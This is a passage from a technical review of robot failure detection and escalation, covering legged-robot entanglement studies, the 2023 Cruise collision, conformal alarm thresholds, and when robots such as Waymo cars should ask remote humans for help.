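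A larger outdoor test gave much worse results. In *ForEnt*, Kirdwichai and Tarapore (2026) walked another four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, through about 1.7 km of woodland. A person steered while a learned policy without vision controlled the legs. The robot got stuck or fell 69 times, about once every 25 m. It failed 33 times from tripping over rigid objects such as logs and 21 times from getting entangled in vegetation. In the remaining cases, the body rested on an obstacle or the feet sank into soft ground.

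The frequency partly reflects the choice of sites, since the goal was to record failures. Even so, these results show that training a policy to walk blind does not by itself solve the problem of unseen obstacles, especially for a robot with less ground clearance than ANYmal.

Kirdwichai and Tarapore also ran the momentum observer from Yim and colleagues on their recordings, with a lower gain of 5 per second. It detected entanglement when the robot moved steadily, but its true-positive rate over the whole dataset was only 16.81%. The observer is based on the assumption that the robot's body moves smoothly, so any unexplained torque in a leg is attributed to an external force. This assumption fails on uneven ground, where the body pitches and jolts.

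The 16.81% is probably not the share of events that raised an alarm, because no whole number out of the 69 events, or out of the 21 entanglements, gives that percentage. It may be the share of moments in time that were flagged. A brief alarm during a long entanglement would then score poorly, even though it could have stopped the robot. The study gives no false-positive rate, so it is unclear whether a lower threshold would have been practical.

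An arm bolted to a table does not have this problem because its base stays still. The same method could therefore work well for the tray robot but fail on a robot that carries the tray while walking or driving over rough floors.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Detecting contact does not help if the robot mistakes it for another kind of contact and responds to that instead. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response to the crash, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical errors.

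According to an account of Exponent's findings in Carrier Management (2024), an insurance publication, the Cruise car could not have predicted the accident. It slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit the woman. After she fell, most of her body except her legs was outside the lidar's view. The car's left wheel ran over her before the car stopped.

The Cruise robotaxi's software registered the collision but classified the frontal impact as a side impact. Instead of staying where it was, the car pulled forward about 20 feet (6 m) at 7.7 miles an hour, dragging the pedestrian underneath. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* also reports that the car was trying to reach the kerb. The software did not register that the car was already in the kerbside lane, because its estimated location was wrong.

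The classification mattered because, according to the recall report that NHTSA published for 950 Cruise systems, the Collision Detection Subsystem both detected collisions and selected the response. In many cases the car would pull out of traffic, and in others it would stay still, depending partly on whether the impact was frontal or from the side. In the terms used by Haddadin and colleagues, detection succeeded but isolation failed, and the reaction relied on isolation, so a more sensitive collision detector would not have fixed the problem.

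Bryant Walker Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. These are reasons for caution about the report's account of how the companies behaved. There is less reason to doubt its account of the technical error, which Cruise acknowledged in its public statement.

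A rule that accounts for the cost of mistakes could have led to a different manoeuvre. Let $p$ be the probability that a person is trapped under the car, $C_{\text{drag}}$ the harm from driving on in that case, and $C_{\text{block}}$ the harm from blocking the lane when nobody is there. Pulling over is the better choice only if

$$p\,C_{\text{drag}} < (1-p)\,C_{\text{block}}.$$

If dragging someone is 10,000 times worse than blocking the lane, moving is justified only when $p$ is below about 0.01%. The car had hit a pedestrian and its software had lost track of most of her body, so the software would have needed very strong evidence to justify moving.

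Haddadin and colleagues warn that simply stopping an arm after a collision also has risks, because the arm may trap the person it has hit. If the controller froze the tray robot's last commanded position, the arm would keep pressing with 5 newtons because that position is 5 mm beyond the tray. Moving the target back to the arm's actual position removes this force without making the arm retreat.

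## Alarm thresholds and what their guarantees cover

Software raises an alarm when a torque residual or novelty score crosses a threshold. Haddadin and colleagues set the threshold a small margin above the largest residual recorded without contact, but this doesn't establish how often a successful run will cross it. Conformal prediction instead sets the threshold by rank among the scores of past successful runs, which limits the rate of false alarms.

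### From past runs to a threshold

Suppose engineers set aside $n$ successful runs of the tray robot for calibration. They keep only the highest score from each run, $M_i$, because a run raises an alarm if its score crosses the threshold even once. For a tolerated false-alarm rate $\delta$, they compute

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

and use the $k$-th smallest $M_i$ as the threshold. This version is called split conformal prediction, because the calibration runs are separate from the data used to fit the score.

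The limit on false alarms comes from counting. Take one more successful run under the same conditions. If all $n+1$ runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new run has the same chance of holding any rank among them. It raises a false alarm only if it holds one of the top $n+1-k$ ranks, so, leaving out ties,

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \delta.$$

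The argument works for any distribution of scores. With 50 runs and $\delta = 5\%$, $k$ is 48.45 rounded up to 49, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score and the false-alarm probability is $2/51$, or 3.9%.

The highest threshold this method can set is the highest calibration score, which a new run exceeds with probability $1/(n+1)$. The method therefore cannot achieve a low false-alarm rate with a small calibration set.

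| Successful calibration runs | Rank of the threshold for 5% | Lowest rate the runs can support |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 9.1% |
| 19 | 19th | 5.0% |
| 50 | 49th | 2.0% |
| 100 | 96th | 1.0% |

When the rank exceeds $n$, Podolinsky and colleagues set the threshold to infinity, so the detector never raises an alarm. Their real-robot tests had only 12 to 14 successful calibration runs each, which rules out any rate below about 7%.

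Software that takes an ordinary quantile, without the $n+1$ correction, hides this problem. With ten runs and $\delta = 1\%$, it returns the highest score without warning, although the false-alarm probability is 9.1%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a failure detector, uses the uncorrected quantile and accordingly calls its error level approximate.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected, whereas a robot works with just one. If the threshold is the second-highest of 50 scores, there is a 28% chance that its true false-alarm rate is above 5%. Using the highest score reduces this chance to $0.95^{50}$, or 7.7%, and reducing it below 5% takes 59 runs. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a binomial distribution to choose the threshold's rank and get this stricter kind of guarantee. The guarantee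 requires independent runs from a single distribution.

### Thresholds that vary over a run

A constant threshold has to be above the highest scores of a normal run. Suppose the tray robot's score averages 1 while the arm reaches for the rack and 5 while the tray slides in, and normally stays within 2 of each stage's average. The constant threshold is then about 7, so a score of 4 during the reach raises no alarm, even though scores in that stage normally stay below 3.

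A conformal band follows the usual course of the score instead. Engineers divide the calibration runs into two groups and use the first to compute the mean score $\mu(t)$ at each moment. For each run in the second group, with score $\eta_i(t)$, they find the largest deviation from that mean:

$$R_i = \max_t \frac{|\eta_i(t) - \mu(t)|}{s(t)}.$$

The scale $s(t)$ can widen the band when scores normally vary more. Engineers rank the values $R_i$ as before, and the chosen value $R^*$ gives the threshold $\mu(t) + R^* s(t)$. In the example, with $s(t) = 1$ and $R^* = 2$, the threshold is 3 during the reach and 7 during the insertion. Each $R_i$ covers a whole run, so the counting argument still limits the share of good runs that trigger an alarm at any point.

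Only the second group counts towards the rank. If engineers divide 50 runs evenly, the lowest false-alarm rate they can support is $1/26$, or 3.8%. With ten runs divided the same way, it is 17%. The band also depends on timing. If the arm reaches the rack early, a normal insertion score of 5 exceeds the threshold of 3 set for that moment and raises a false alarm. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* suggests that constant thresholds gave fewer false alarms in its tests of FIPER partly because a policy may do parts of a task in a different order or at an uneven pace.

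A simpler time-varying threshold takes a quantile of the scores at each time step separately. This does not limit false alarms over a whole run, because each step is another chance to cross the threshold. If each of 20 steps had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of good runs would raise one. Scores at neighbouring steps are usually similar, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

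### FIPER's proposition and its test results

FIPER's guarantee is Proposition 1 of the paper. For a new successful run $\tau$ from the same distribution as the calibration runs,

$$P\big(\exists t : F(\tau_{:t}) = 1\big) \le \delta,$$

where $F(\tau_{:t}) = 1$ means that FIPER raises an alarm at time $t$. Because FIPER requires both of its scores to be high, every FIPER alarm is also an alarm from the action score alone, and calibration already limits those to a share $\delta$ of good runs. Detectors that accept either score don't get this benefit. Their two false-alarm rates can add up to $2\delta$, so a 5% limit overall would require calibrating each score at 2.5%.

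Proposition 1 covers the constant threshold and the band. It does not cover the step-by-step threshold, which gave FIPER its best overall score.

False alarm rates exceeded their targets even for the thresholds that the guarantee covers. The published results are averages over ten settings of $\delta$ from 1% to 10%, so the average target was 5.5%. The band raised false alarms on 16% of successful runs and the constant threshold on 13%. The paper's explanation is that the tests included altered scenes, to which the proposition does not apply. This is plausible, because about 171 of the 260 successful test runs in the block-sorting task came from altered scenes.

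Two other choices may have contributed. The experimenters used the same runs to train the novelty score and to calibrate its threshold, although the proposition requires separate runs. Training lowers the score on those runs, so the threshold may be too low for new ones. The effect on FIPER as a whole could be small, because its action score needs no trained network. The two real-robot tasks also had only ten calibration runs each, enough for the 10% setting but not for the other nine settings. The paper suggests that separate data and larger calibration sets might help.

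### Guarantees that include missed failures

None of these thresholds limits how many failures a detector misses. In the earlier example, an image monitor that met a 5% limit on false alarms could detect at most 7% of the screws.

Limiting missed failures requires examples of failure. Podolinsky and colleagues use a method called learn then test. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the threshold exceeds a maximum false-alarm rate or catches less than a minimum share of failures by the time the mistake becomes apparent. The software counts errors on the calibration runs and computes how likely such a good result would be if the hypothesis were true. It keeps only the thresholds for which this is very unlikely and chooses the one that catches the most failures in time. If no threshold passes, the method abstains.

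The test is strict because it must account for trying many thresholds. With 80 successful calibration runs and a false-alarm target of 20%, a threshold can pass only if it raises an alarm on at most 6 of them. This strictness ensures that both targets hold with at least 90% probability over the choice of calibration runs.

Podolinsky and colleagues compared this method with the highest-score conformal rule in 14 simulated tests. The table shows the average results for a false-alarm target of 20%. Learn then test also had to guarantee catching at least 35% of failures in time, and it abstained in seven of the tests.

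| Method | Familiar tasks: false alarms | Familiar tasks: failures caught in time | New tasks: false alarms | New tasks: failures caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn then test (7 tests) | 10.4% | 58.1% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| Conformal rule (14 tests) | 19.2% | 72.9% | 37.2% | 61.8% |

The conformal rule's guarantee applies to the average over calibration sets, not to each one. On familiar tasks, its average of 19.2% is consistent with that guarantee, even though it met the 20% target in only 57% of the tests. Podolinsky and colleagues present this as a sign that the rule gives a false sense of safety.

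Neither method has a guarantee on new tasks. On those tasks, learn then test met the false-alarm target in 71% of its tests, compared with 21% for the conformal rule. The comparison somewhat favours learn then test, because the 71% excludes tests in which it abstained. Learn then test also raised fewer alarms and therefore caught fewer failures.

The method needs much more data than conformal prediction. Each simulated calibration set contained 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures, with the time of each failure labelled. Labelling cost only about one cent per failed run, but the robot still had to fail about a hundred times. The real-robot calibration sets were too small for the method to be useful.

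The detection guarantee also applies only to the mix of failures in the calibration set. If that set contains missed grasps and dropped objects but no jams, a detector could meet the 35% target and still miss every jam involving a screw.

### Judging a batch of finished runs

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, avoid novelty scores altogether. They ask whether the policy performs worse in its new surroundings than its training allows. Their training method produces an upper bound $\overline{C}$ on the policy's average cost under training conditions, where a failed grasp might cost 1 and a successful one 0. After $n$ trials in the new surroundings with average cost $C_{\text{new}}$, the detector declares the conditions OOD if

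$$C_{\text{new}} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}} - \overline{C} > 0.$$

The square root term accounts for chance variation in a small number of trials. The false-positive rate is at most $\delta'$ plus the probability that the bound $\overline{C}$ is wrong.

For a policy that grasps mugs, the bound was 0.1, with a 1% chance of being wrong. Setting $\delta'$ to 4% limits the false positive rate to 5%. The detector then declares the conditions OOD only if at least six of ten new trials fail, or at least 23 of 100. When the experimenters had a real robot arm grasp bowls instead of mugs, the detector needed three attempts to declare the conditions OOD.

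A new tablecloth would not trigger this detector as long as the tray still slid in. A screw that stayed in place would trigger it after a few jams, even if no camera could see the screw. But the detector needs the result of each complete trial, so it can't stop the arm during the first jam.

The same approach also limits how often the detector wrongly labels conditions as familiar when performance has worsened. The detector can also output "unknown", as it often does in borderline cases, and those outputs don't count as errors. The limit therefore doesn't guarantee that the detector will detect most harmful changes. The approach also needs a lot of data. Farid and colleagues used 500 simulated mugs for the grasping policy and 20,000 simulated environments for a drone.

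### When conditions change

A conformal limit on false alarms covers only successful runs, so a screw that jams the tray does not invalidate it. A new tablecloth can invalidate it, because the tray still slides in but the score may be higher than in any calibration run. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists slower causes, including hardware wear and sensor drift, and calls for adaptive calibration or refitting in long deployments. Updating the policy can also invalidate the limit because it changes the robot's behaviour, so engineers should recalibrate after each update.

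If the total variation distance between the distributions of successful runs in calibration and in use is $d$, the false-alarm rate is at most $\delta + d$. With $\delta = 5\%$ and $d = 0.1$, the limit is 15%. *C-GRPO* (2026) gives a related bound for language models and reports that the actual loss was much smaller than the worst case, even under a severe shift.

Only the distance between the distributions of each run's highest score matters here. Estimating it requires successful runs from the new conditions, and engineers who have enough of those can recalibrate instead. Recalibrating on 19 successful runs with the new tablecloth would restore a 5% limit.

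*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes two families of methods for cases where recalibration isn't enough. One adjusts the weights of the calibration runs in advance. If half of those runs took place at night but the robot does 90% of its work at night, each night run would count 1.8 times and each day run 0.2 times. The weights are easy to calculate for a known difference such as the time of day, but hard to estimate from camera images. The other family adjusts the threshold in response to past errors, which requires finding out whether earlier alarms were correct.

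A third approach is to make the calibration runs more varied. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) reruns a VLA with clutter, unfamiliar objects or reworded instructions, and uses these runs to train and calibrate a detector based on SAFE. In real-world tests, AUROC rose from 0.26 to 0.38 with $\pi_0$ and from 0.55 to 0.67 with $\pi_0$-FAST. Values below 0.5 do not necessarily mean worse than guessing here, because the curve uses only nine threshold settings and may cover only part of the usual range.

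The results look weaker when measured by F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed failures. For $\pi_0$ on the real robot, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73 because more than half the runs failed. Rajaprakash and colleagues do not assume that the varied runs are exchangeable with the originals, so the improvement is empirical and does not restore a guarantee. In simulation, they also chose added objects that would not obstruct the robot's normal path.

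### How often an alarm is right

The share of alarms that are correct depends partly on how often the robot fails, so a 5% false-alarm rate does not mean that 95% of alarms are correct. *SAFE* can be misread on this point, because it describes a score outside the 95% band as grounds to declare a failure with "nominal confidence" of 95%.

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs and 2% of them fail. Its detector has the same rates as FIPER with its best-scoring threshold, which caught 91% of failures and raised no alarm on 65% of successful runs.

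| Outcome | Runs | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Success | 980 | 343 | 637 |

About 18 of the 361 alarms, or one in twenty, are correct, so the operator answering them may soon stop taking them seriously.

If the false-alarm rate were 5% and the detector still caught 91% of failures, there would be 49 false alarms, and about 27% of all alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1.86%. Setting a conformal threshold for that rate requires at least 53 successful calibration runs. Raising the threshold would probably make the detector miss more failures.

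Learn then test gives a minimum for the share of correct alarms because it limits both kinds of error. If a share $\pi$ of all runs fail, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ and the detector catches at least a share $\beta$ of failures, then

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) \ge \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

With the 20% and 35% targets from the comparison above, Podolinsky and colleagues report a guarantee that at least 70.7% of alarms are correct. That figure depends on how often the robot fails, and about 58% of their calibration runs were failures. For a robot that fails in 2% of its runs, the same targets guarantee only that at least 3.4% of alarms are correct.

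## Calling a human for help

Escalation means handing a decision or task to a human, and it includes what the robot does while it waits. If a tray jams on a screw that the camera does not show, the software has to judge whether the jam is worth a person's time and keep the arm from doing damage until someone answers. That person then needs enough information to find the screw.

### When help is worth the interruption

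Let $p$ be the probability that the run fails without help, $q$ the probability that a call for help would prevent that failure, $L$ the cost of the failure and $c$ the cost of the interruption. The robot should ask when the expected gain from help exceeds the cost of interrupting someone:

$$p\,q\,L > c.$$

Suppose a bent runner costs \$200 to replace, a person beside the rack would prevent the damage nine times out of ten, and each interruption costs \$4. Calling is worthwhile if $p$ is above $4/(0.9 \times 200)$, or 2.2%. An alarm that is right one time in twenty (5%), as in the previous section's base-rate example, therefore justifies a call. A remote operator who cannot see the screw might prevent the damage only one time in ten, which raises the threshold to 20%, so the same alarm would not justify calling one.

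The rule assumes that help never spoils a run that would have succeeded. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which human intervention was sometimes unnecessary or harmful. If a person spoils a good run with probability $u$, the expected gain falls by $(1-p)\,u\,L$. With $p$ at 5% and $q$ at 90%, a $u$ of just under 5% cancels the benefit.

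The cost $c$ also changes during the day and is higher when the operator is busy with another robot. Frequent false alarms can lower $q$ too, because people who expect them respond late or not at all. Jiang and colleagues call this alert fatigue.

### Watching the robot or waiting for its call

Either the person or the robot can start an intervention. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) describes Sirius, a system in which an operator watches the robot continuously and takes over with a hand controller when it makes a mistake or is about to. This arrangement is meant to make the work reliable, and the paper reports that human and robot together succeeded every time on four contact-heavy tasks, such as fitting gears onto shafts.

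A person watching the robot can react to things that no detector measures, and someone beside the rack might notice the screw before the tray reaches it. But the operator in the Sirius experiments took about 2 seconds to react, long enough for 15 robot actions. In the earlier example, the force on the jammed tray grows by 100 newtons per second, so it would reach 200 newtons in that time unless the motors hit their limit first. Liu and colleagues also list the need for constant monitoring as a limitation.

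If the robot asks for help itself, one person can supervise several robots, but nobody is called when the detector misses a failure. ThriftyDAgger (2021), an early method of this kind, asks for help based on novelty and risk and keeps interventions within a budget. *ILeSiA* (Vanc, Franzese and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the methods that save the expert's effort for the situations where it matters most.

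Their own system accepts a stop signal from either side. Software compresses each camera frame to 12 numbers, then estimates a risk $\mu$ and the uncertainty $\sigma$ of that estimate. It pauses the robot when

$$\mu + \sigma > 0.5,$$

so an unfamiliar picture can stop the robot even if it resembles no known fault. The supervisor then confirms or rejects the fault, and the software learns from the answer. After training on four videos of a robot picking up a peg, the system classified 92% of test frames correctly and caught nearly all the risky ones. It would probably not pause for the screw, because a tray halfway along its runner is a familiar sight and both numbers would stay low.

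### Learning when a request pays off

A fixed rule is the simplest way for a robot to decide when to call for help. Jiang and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, used one as the baseline for a robot that explores tunnel-like spaces. The robot asks for help if it has moved less than 0.04 m in 12 seconds, or if the area it has explored has not grown for 10 seconds. A similar rule with smaller distances would detect the jammed tray without any knowledge of screws. But 12 seconds is far too long for an arm to keep pushing, so a force limit would have to act first.

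Their alternative is a learned policy that chooses at each step whether to continue or to ask. They trained it by reinforcement learning on recordings of 134 simulated episodes. Its input is a recent history of the robot's speed, movement and explored area, along with maps of the nearby ground. Training gives the policy one point when the explored area grows and takes one away when it does not. If a person responds to a request and the area then grows by $\Delta$, the policy earns

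$$r = 1 + \frac{10}{1 + e^{-\Delta}},$$

which is between 6 and 11 points. A request costs one point if the help achieves nothing, or if nobody helps and the robot makes progress anyway. In terms of the decision rule, the training treats an interruption as cheap compared with the gain from useful help.

The network also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person would help. These predictions improve the network's internal features but do not themselves trigger requests for help.

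Jiang and colleagues first tested the policy in simulation, with operators modelled on 27 real ones. They compared it with the fixed rule and with LinUCB, a simpler learning method that optimises for only the immediate reward.

| Simulated operator | How the robot decides | Area explored | Time to recover | Area per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Fixed rule | 199 m² | 70.5 s | 8.3 m² |
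| Expert | LinUCB | 224 m² | 38.7 s | 16.8 m² |
| Expert | Learned policy | 232 m² | 29.1 s | 21.1 m² |
| Novice | Fixed rule | 190 m² | 100.6 s | 4.7 m² |
| Novice | LinUCB | 206 m² | 56.7 s | 13.2 m² |
| Novice | Learned policy | 217 m² | 41.2 s | 16.7 m² |

LinUCB achieved most of the gain over the fixed rule, so much of that gain came from learning of any kind. The simulated operators also replied immediately, so the recovery times don't include the wait for a person.

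In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 robot states with and without help. Help added 7.7 m² of explored area on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.5 to 9.0 m². This average is an estimate of the gain from help in the decision rule.

Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors. Each person did three ten-minute sessions while also checking the labels of objects the robot had detected.

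| Measure | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Requests per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot explored 14% more with the learned policy than with the fixed rule, and it interrupted people less. Workload was highest in the sessions without requests, when participants had to keep checking the robot themselves. Average recovery time fell from 14.0 to 11.0 seconds, but not by a statistically significant amount. The differences in trust and in how useful people found the requests were not significant either.

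The comparison of 47% with 63% may be slightly unfair to the fixed rule, because its requests had less time to succeed. A request counts as successful only if progress follows before the next one, and the fixed rule's requests came about every 35 seconds, compared with every 56 seconds for the learned policy.

The records cannot be broken down by type of failure, so the study does not show how well either method handled obstructions. It does support using the history of movement to decide when to ask a human for help, which would be useful when a tray has stopped.

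### A question or a pair of hands

A person can answer some requests for help in a sentence. KnowNo (2023), as described in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), uses conformal prediction with a language model that plans in words. When the model is too uncertain which plan fits the user's instruction, the robot asks for help. The method assumes the robot can carry out any plan, so it cannot represent a jam.

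Yuan and colleagues remove that assumption with a method called uncertainty-aware policy steering. The robot's policy proposes ten movements. A learned model of the scene predicts what each would look like, and a vision-language model describes the predictions in words. It then treats the distinct outcomes as options in a multiple-choice question and adds "none of the above".

Conformal prediction determines which options remain. For each calibration run, the software finds the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct option and subtracts it from 1. With 80 runs and a target of 85%, the threshold $\hat q$ is the 69th smallest of these scores. During use, the robot keeps the set

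$$C(x) = \{\,y : P(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \hat q\,\}.$$

If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user which one they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control and correct the movement.

An overconfident model would make these sets less useful. One test instruction was to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side". If all ten proposals use the right-hand hole, a model asked directly would probably choose that hole with high confidence. Yuan and colleagues instead have the model list what the user might mean, estimate how likely each meaning is, and then score the options under each one. If it estimates a 10% chance that the user is left-handed, about 10% of the probability goes to "none of the above".

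The intervention rate, which is the share of a run's time steps during which a person intervenes, was compared with the rates of two older methods. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over at will. In EnsembleDAgger, the robot asks for help when several copies of its policy disagree.

| Task | Policy steering | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup (real) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
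| Inserting a block (real) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

These figures depend on the method of counting. A question to the user counts as one time step, although reading and answering it takes much longer, which favours policy steering. But the rate also ignores the time a person spends watching under HG-DAgger, which favours HG-DAgger. Those two methods nearly tied on the block task, and EnsembleDAgger did clearly worse on all three tasks.

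Asking questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points compared with a version without calibration, a difference of three runs with 20 trials per condition.

None of this would make the robot call for help before the tray reaches the screw. A scene model trained on clean runners would predict that the tray slides in, and the vision-language model would confidently approve the push. The method's guarantee assumes that the descriptions match what the movements do, and the screw breaks that assumption. The method also checks its options only two or three times per task, so it could be slow to respond to a jam.

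### Trying again before asking

A robot can often try to free itself before it calls anyone. Suppose an attempt costs $t$ and works with probability $r$. Trying first costs $t + (1-r)c$ on average, while asking at once costs $c$, so an attempt is worthwhile if

$$t < r\,c.$$

Any risk of damage during the attempt belongs in $t$.

Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, tested a fixed sequence of recovery attempts. When a camera-based detector flags an anomaly, the robot pauses for a few seconds. If the anomaly persists, the robot shifts its arm by about 2 cm. If that does not help, it restarts from a position similar to ones that previously led to success. The table gives the number of successes for each kind of attempt.

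| Attempt | Reaching a door handle | Putting an object in a bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 of 48 | 3 of 37 |
| Small movement | 3 of 45 | 2 of 31 |
| Restart | 9 of 42 | 7 of 29 |

With this sequence, the robot reached the door handle in 15 of 20 disturbed runs, and in none without it. The gain on the bowl task was much smaller, from 12 to 15 of 25 runs.

On the door task, a 5-second pause worked one time in sixteen. By the rule above, such a pause is worthwhile only if avoiding a call for help is worth more than 80 seconds of delay. This may understate the value of pausing, because some of the attempts followed false alarms.

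The order of the attempts may also make restarting look more effective than it is. On the bowl task, the experimenters removed each disturbance after 5 to 8 seconds, so a pause of 4 to 5 seconds would often have ended while the disturbance was still there. The restart came last, when the disturbance was more likely to be gone. Santhanam and colleagues suggest testing each response separately.

An obstruction such as a screw will still be there after eight seconds. Most failed runs on the door task involved collisions with the handle that the camera-based detector missed, so the method was weakest at detecting collisions, which matter most here.

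Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, correct the robot's actions before a failure happens. Their software gives each combination of state and action a score $h$, based on whether the camera can see the target object, whether the view is familiar and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp. A second network estimates the lowest score that lies ahead:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = \min\big(h(s_t, a_t),\; \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\big),$$

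where $\gamma$ is a discount factor for later scores. If $Q$ is negative, the software changes the action in small steps in the direction that raises $Q$ fastest. It halts the robot if ten steps are not enough.

In real-world tests with displaced objects and unusual starting positions, success rose from 20–25% to 100% on two tasks, with 50 runs per condition. Fifty successes out of 50 are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The 25% baseline figure must also be inexact, because 25% of 50 runs is 12.5.

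Ahmed and Begum claim this reliability only for objects within 5 cm and 30 degrees of their demonstrated positions. They trained $Q$ in a simulation without contact forces and found that 8% of real grasp failures looked like successes in the simulation. None of the three criteria measures whether something blocks the arm, so $Q$ could stay positive while the tray pushes against the screw.

They also tested disagreement among five copies of a policy as a warning signal. Its AUROC was 0.525, close to chance, because the copies tended to agree on the same wrong action. This is a reason to be cautious about robots that call for help only when their networks disagree.

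A retry can be useful even if it fails, because it shows whether the cause is still there. Suppose one in five jams comes from a fixed object that always stops the tray in the same place, and other snags recur in the same place one time in twenty. If the arm backs off, tries again gently and jams at the same point, the probability of a fixed object rises from 20% to

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.05} \approx 83\%.$$

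A third attempt would add little, and each push could scratch the runner. One gentle retry followed by a call to a human seems a sensible default for the tray.

### While the robot waits

No single response is safe for every robot. An arm that holds its last command may keep pressing on whatever it has hit, and one that goes limp may drop the tray. Backing off usually works for the tray because the space behind it was clear when it passed through a moment earlier. The retreat could still fail if the tray has hooked under the screw head, so the controller should also watch the joint torques while backing off.

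A car can create danger by stopping. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, driverless Waymo taxis stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. According to text messages in Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), the mayor told Waymo's chief executive that one car was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire. In the 2023 Cruise collision, however, the car should not have moved. Whether stopping or moving is safer therefore depends on the car's surroundings, which it may not be able to sense.

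A robot can also run out of power while it waits for help. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. An arm bolted to a table can wait for hours, but a drone can hover only until its battery runs low, so its designers need to decide in advance where it should land if nobody replies.

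### What a remote operator can know

A remote operator may see the same pictures as the policy. The operator's ability to detect the screw would then be limited by how well those pictures can reveal it, and video compression could lower that limit but not raise it. This is an inference from the mathematics, since none of the studies in this section tested operators on obstructions they could not see.

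In the experiments with *ILeSiA*, Vanc and colleagues avoided the problem by making sure that the camera showed enough for the supervisor to identify each fault. Otherwise, the supervisor might have rejected correct alarms. The software would then have learned to treat those scenes as safe, making the next alarm less likely.

A person has more general knowledge than the policy. Someone who learns that a tray has stopped dead halfway along a runner may well think of a loose screw, even if the camera image looks normal. The request for help therefore has to include readings from sensors other than the camera. The fixed rule in the CSIRO study sent only a generic request. Adding a label such as "failed insertion" would not help much, because detectors are poor at naming failure types on new tasks.

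In a better message, the robot would report that the tray stopped 200 mm into the rack against a steady force of 5 newtons, probably from the left runner, and that one gentle retry ended at the same point. It should also warn that the camera cannot resolve objects of a few millimetres, so the runner may be blocked even if the image shows nothing there. A short recording from before the contact could also help, because the tray and gripper may now hide the contact point.

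Giving the operator control of the camera might help more than any message, because moving it closer would give them a fair chance of seeing the screw.

The kind of help also has to match the problem. Participants in the CSIRO study placed waypoints on a map to guide the robot around trouble, but a tray on runners has no other route. An operator who takes over the arm can pull the tray out, but might also be tempted to push harder, especially if the controls do not let them feel the force. The operator probably cannot remove the screw with a gripper built for trays, so the useful response is to send someone with a screwdriver.

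Once the runner is clear, the robot should discard any actions it computed before the interruption and take new readings. It should also reset any detector that adds up scores over a run, which may otherwise raise another alarm immediately. A slow first push with a low force limit would show whether the repair worked.

### Many robots asking at once

A support team that copes on a normal day can fail when many robots meet the same problem at once. The clearest example is the San Francisco power cut, when a substation fire cut electricity to about a third of the city and traffic lights went out. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days later, attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals.

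Waymo's cars treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports the company's statement that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, and the slow replies added to the congestion.

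CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for its global fleet. Cyprus Mail puts that fleet at more than 2,500 cars, or at least 35 per worker. That can be enough when cars request help independently. If 500 cars each need one minute of help at different times over an hour, about eight requests arrive per minute and most of the 70 workers are idle. The last car waits about seven minutes, possibly while stopped in a junction, if all 500 requests arrive at once.

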